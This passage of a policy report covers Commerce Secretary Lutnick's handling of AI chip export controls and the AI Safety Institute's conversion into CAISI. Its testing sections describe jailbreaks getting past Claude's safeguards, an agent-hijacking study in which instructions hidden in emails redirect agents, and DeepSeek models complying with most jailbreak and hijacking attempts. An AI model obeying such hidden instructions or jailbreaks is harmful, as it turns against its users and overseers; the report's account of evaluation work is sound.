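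BIS instead issued guidance that explained existing law and created no new licence requirement. It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American software or equipment to make them. BIS first said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but softened this within days, after China objected. It also warned about letting Chinese companies use American chips to train models for military purposes, and listed signs of diversion, such as a data centre that cannot show it has enough power for the chips it is ordering.

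Lutnick's part in the repeal is hard to establish. BIS quoted Kessler in its announcement. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day with David Sacks, who attacked the rule there, and within the week the administration announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The White House had an obvious reason to want the repeal then, though Lutnick had given no sign of wanting to keep the rule.

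### June and July: money for BIS and the H20 reversal

In early June Lutnick defended his department's budget before the Senate and House appropriations subcommittees. The administration wanted to raise BIS funding by almost 60 per cent in the next financial year, from $191 million to $303 million, while cutting heavily elsewhere in the department. Much of the increase would go to enforcement staff. Congress settled on $235 million in January 2026. Lutnick did considerably more on BIS funding than his written answers had promised, although a budget request is the President's as much as his. He also told the subcommittees that, without the diffusion rule, allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre.

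He then flew to London for trade talks with China on 9 and 10 June, where he negotiated alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China had been holding back rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets, and in late May BIS had responded by requiring licences for chip-design software. Lutnick said after the talks that the US would lift such measures as the minerals arrived, openly treating an export control as something to exchange. BIS lifted the software restriction on 2 July.

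The H20 followed. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had assured it of licences, a few days after Huang had met Trump. The licence requirement stayed in place, but the answer would now be yes. Lutnick gave three reasons on television the next day:

- the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip
- selling it would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology
- the sales were part of the deal on rare-earth magnets

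The government banned sales of the H20 in April and allowed them in July. The chip was just as far from Nvidia's best in April, and the argument about dependence applied equally then. That argument is reasonable, since developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to move to Huawei's, but it doesn't explain the reversal. Only the magnets explain the timing, and the evidence best supports Bessent's description of the H20 as a "negotiating chip".

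Trump set the final terms himself. The department issued the first licences in August, after Huang met Trump again. Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales, and said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

Few sales followed, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, and the *Financial Times* reported that officials in Beijing had taken offence at Lutnick's remarks on television, where he said the aim was to get Chinese customers addicted. The remarks may have hurt sales, but China had its own reasons to favour domestic chips, so one interview is unlikely to have decided the matter.

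### Complaints about Lutnick's management

Democrats had been complaining since the spring about how Lutnick ran the department. At the hearing for Paul Dabbar, the nominee for his deputy, Cantwell described "disruption and chaos" at the agency, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Paul Dabbar* (2025). In written questions, she cited press reports that Lutnick was spending much of his time at the White House defending tariffs. She also wrote that he insisted on personally approving every contract and grant above $100,000 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the department's weather and fisheries agency, and that contracts for operating weather satellites had come within hours of expiring.

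In his replies, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published, Dabbar praised the Secretary's "tireless efforts" and the administration's commitment to ending waste. He did not dispute the approval rule. Cantwell wrote that Dabbar had privately told her staff he would end the rule, but in his answer he said only that he knew how important it was to keep contracts moving.

Her examples came from outside BIS, but Reuters reported a similar problem there on 1 August. It said that thousands of export licence applications were stuck and that experienced staff had left. One official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The department answered that BIS "no longer rubber-stamps" applications that raise serious security concerns. That would explain slow decisions on sensitive goods bound for China, but not delays across thousands of applications of kinds that BIS had mostly approved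 in earlier years. The budget increase Lutnick had requested in June could not help quickly, since new staff would take time to hire and train.

### Chip sales to China since then

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both the H200 and the H100 fall within these limits. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, and an American official had accused DeepSeek of obtaining the H100 illicitly. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Kessler as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".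 As with the H20, the President announced the policy and the Commerce Department wrote the terms. Lutnick still ran the department in December 2026, when he agreed to testify on Nvidia.

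## The AI Safety Institute and the case for standards

On 20 January 2025, nine days before the hearing, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Senators wanted to know what this meant for NIST's AI Safety Institute. Lutnick told them the Commerce Department should work on standards and offered its cybersecurity guidance as the model.

### What the institute was

The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The order gave NIST tasks, such as writing guidelines for testing models, but it did not create the institute. Raimondo, then Secretary, did that under the general powers Congress had given NIST to study AI and develop voluntary standards. When Trump revoked the order, he cancelled the tasks, but the institute remained. No law protected it, however, so the next Secretary could close it or change its work without asking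 Congress. In a further order on 23 January, Trump told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

The institute was small. It received $10 million in March 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online reference work, and ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. It could not block a release or require anyone to provide a model.

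The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The testers measured how well the models handled biology, hacking and software development. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) on Claude, which got past its built-in safeguards most of the time.

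In January 2025 the institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the best new attack the testers designed for the model.

### "Standards, not safety"

John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, asked Lutnick how he would approach AI regulation. Lutnick said the department's cybersecurity rules were "the gold standard of the world" and that it should use the same model for AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, he gave nearly the same answer for the rest of the hearing.

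Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked what would replace the institute and how soon, calling the institute one of the "very few things we were not arguing about" in AI policy. Lutnick answered that AI standards modeled on cybersecurity standards could win support from both parties. Schatz said he was still unclear on what the government was doing instead and promised to follow up in writing. The official record lists no written answers to him.

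Todd Young asked for a commitment to NIST's voluntary standards work, and Lutnick said he was happy to support it with a "light-touch model". When Ted Budd worried that Congress might regulate AI while China took the lead, Lutnick said America had won the internet by doing it "the American way" and should now set AI standards that the world would meet. The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority reprinted this answer in a press release, *Senators Agree, Howard Lutnick Will Refocus Commerce Department on American Innovation* (2025).

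Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman, said the institute had politicised AI standards by copying European rules on climate change assessments and misinformation. He asked Lutnick to return NIST to "measurement science" and make sure its guidance was not a "Trojan horse for social policy", and Lutnick agreed. Nextgov's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025) presented this exchange as part of a general preference for less regulation.

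Cruz had a point about NIST's guidance, but his criticism of the institute was weaker. NIST's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI lists environmental impacts and false information, although no company had to follow it. The institute's published tests of Claude and o1 were already measurement science, covering biology, hacking and software.

Maria Cantwell then asked Lutnick to work with her, Young and Cruz on an AI Safety Institute that Congress could agree to authorise. He said he would be delighted to work on a model for American AI standards, adding that "it is standards, not safety", though the two "may end up with the exact same concept".

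Lutnick's answer could satisfy everyone because the senators meant different things by "standards." Thune and Young wanted an alternative to regulation, and Budd wanted American influence abroad. Cruz wanted social questions removed, while Schatz and Cantwell wanted somebody to keep testing models. Lutnick never had to say whether the testing would continue.

### How the cybersecurity framework works

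NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. The current version, published in 2024, lists 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organisations choose how to achieve each outcome. For example, an organisation should check that its backups are intact before restoring data from them, but the framework does not specify which software to use.

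A hospital using the framework would start by listing the outcomes it already achieves, which make up its current profile. It would then write a target profile based on its risks and budget, compare the two, and decide which gaps to close first. It might find that it makes backups every night but has never tried to restore one. NIST does not inspect the hospital or issue a certificate.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework gets its force from other institutions. Federal agencies have had to use it since Trump ordered them to in 2017. Companies write it into contracts with suppliers, insurers ask about it, and Ohio gives firms that follow it a legal defence against data breach lawsuits. This is an achievement for a document that binds no private company, and Lutnick was right that other countries use it too.

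In a written question, John Hickenlooper pointed out that small businesses struggle to apply NIST's cybersecurity guidance and that many large companies remain open to preventable attacks. Lutnick replied that NIST's work was "the gold standard for the world" and that he would build on it by creating AI standards. "Gold standard" describes the quality of the guidance better than its results. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, through a system that did not require a second proof of identity at login. NIST's framework covers that protection, but following it is voluntary.

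### Does the analogy hold?

NIST had already applied this approach to AI. In January 2023, as Congress had instructed, it published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Lutnick did not mention it in any of these answers. Such a framework gives developers and their customers a shared vocabulary, and a bank can use it to decide what to ask before buying an AI model. It costs little, and companies can adapt it to very different uses.

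It is much less useful for finding out whether a new model is dangerous. A cybersecurity team knows roughly what it has to protect, and decades of break-ins have shown which protections work. AI developers often do not know what a new model can do until someone tests it. Measuring the risks is part of the AI framework, but a developer can follow every step and still miss a dangerous ability because its tests were too easy. In the hijacking study, a developer that relied on the existing attacks would have put the risk at 11 per cent, when a determined attacker could reach 81 per cent.

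The incentives also differ. A company that neglects cybersecurity usually bears much of the damage itself, so it has reason to follow voluntary advice. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, so the developer has less reason to spend money on preventing such attacks. Competition also gives the developer a reason to release quickly. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack.

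Testing before release has its own weaknesses. The institute depended on companies' goodwill and had little time with each model, and a Chinese developer would never have agreed to take part. Testing also needs standards, because a model's score can change a great deal with the number of attempts and the tools that testers allow it. Those standards are useful only if somebody runs the tests, so Lutnick's contrast between standards and safety is misleading.

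### The written answers

Hickenlooper asked whether voluntary standards for independent evaluation of models, by a separate unit within the developer or by an outside party, could help American companies keep their lead. Lutnick answered that American leadership on AI standards was "vitally important" and that he looked forward to working with the senator. The Senate Commerce Committee's collection of these answers includes a similar reply to Cantwell, who asked whether NIST should keep developing tests for reliability and safety. Lutnick endorsed leadership on standards and promised to work on her legislation, but did not mention the tests.

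He was more forthcoming with Amy Klobuchar. She and Thune had a bill directing the department to issue standards for testing high-risk AI outside defence, and Lutnick agreed to review it and work with them.

Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked whether biased and discriminatory AI was a problem. Lutnick wrote, "I believe AI should be held to the highest standards." When Markey asked for his plan to deal with bias in health care, education, employment and criminal justice, Lutnick repeated the phrase but did not say what the standards would measure.

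Markey also asked him to keep NIST's programme for testing facial recognition, but Lutnick promised only to review it. His hesitation was strange, since the programme is a good example of the measurement science he had promised Cruz. In 2019, during Trump's first term, NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST can measure this bias as an error rate without taking a position on social policy.

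### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, which would have hit the institute hard because nearly all its staff were new. The dismissals in March were far fewer, numbering in the dozens across NIST.

In March *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new version of their research agreement. NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. It asked members to reduce "ideological bias" instead. Lutnick had been Secretary for only a few weeks, and nothing public shows that he wrote the change, but it closely matches what he had promised Cruz.

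On 3 June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The complaint was odd because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and because Lutnick had presented standards to senators as the alternative to regulation.

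The new task list departed less from the old institute's work than his statement did. SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, reported that CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government for testing, help to write voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the old institute had also tested for. The larger changes were that CAISI would also evaluate foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and oppose "burdensome" regulation of American companies by other governments.

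### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first major study of foreign models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some of its own, and ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable weights on its own computers. The main findings were:

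- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- Agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.
- With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
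- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security results support a warning to companies that want to build agents on these models. They are weaker evidence of a lasting difference between countries, since the institute had found in 2024 that known jailbreaks mostly worked on Claude too. The cost finding depends on the prices companies charged that month. It also seems to conflict with Lutnick's testimony that DeepSeek worked "dirt cheap", although he was talking about training and CAISI measured the cost of use.

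Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified open models, called the study a political attack on open research. He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor and no sign of the models sending data to China, yet used the language of a security threat. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it does not affect the jailbreak and hijacking results. Other parts of the study are harder for outsiders to check because CAISI did not release all of its test questions. The study also did not examine how DeepSeek trained its models, so it neither supports nor weakens Lutnick's accusation of theft.

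The test of Chinese narratives is hard to reconcile with the complaint that helped end the old institute. Cruz had objected to misinformation as a subject for NIST. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the word from its risk framework but told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which narrowed the subject to China's misinformation.

### What CAISI does now

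| Work | AI Safety Institute, January 2025 | CAISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models before release | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Joint tests with Britain | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and labelling of AI-generated content | Part of the consortium's work | Dropped |
| Published evaluations of Chinese models | None | Regular |

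The testing that Lutnick would not promise in January 2025 has continued and expanded. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the three new agreements cover testing before and after release, and that CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions. NIST also lists evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and an arrangement to help test AI systems that federal agencies buy. Helping to test those purchases could give CAISI's methods the kind of force that contracts gave the cybersecurity framework.

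The international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, still exists but has also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding the network, although the name CAISI did not exist until seven months after that first meeting.

The name has since changed again. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and by November NIST was calling the centre CAISSI. The work looks much the same as before. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. When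 the task is something like making a pathogen, measuring uplift is a safety test, even if it isn't called one.

CAISI's limited capacity is a bigger problem than its name. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, the White House had to put together a task force in a hurry. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later, and argues for using CAISI to prevent such surprises. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has estimated that CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, ten times what the institute received in 2024. He sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, the step Cantwell had asked Lutnick to support. Such a law would make it harder for a later Secretary to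 close the centre or redirect it as freely as Lutnick did.
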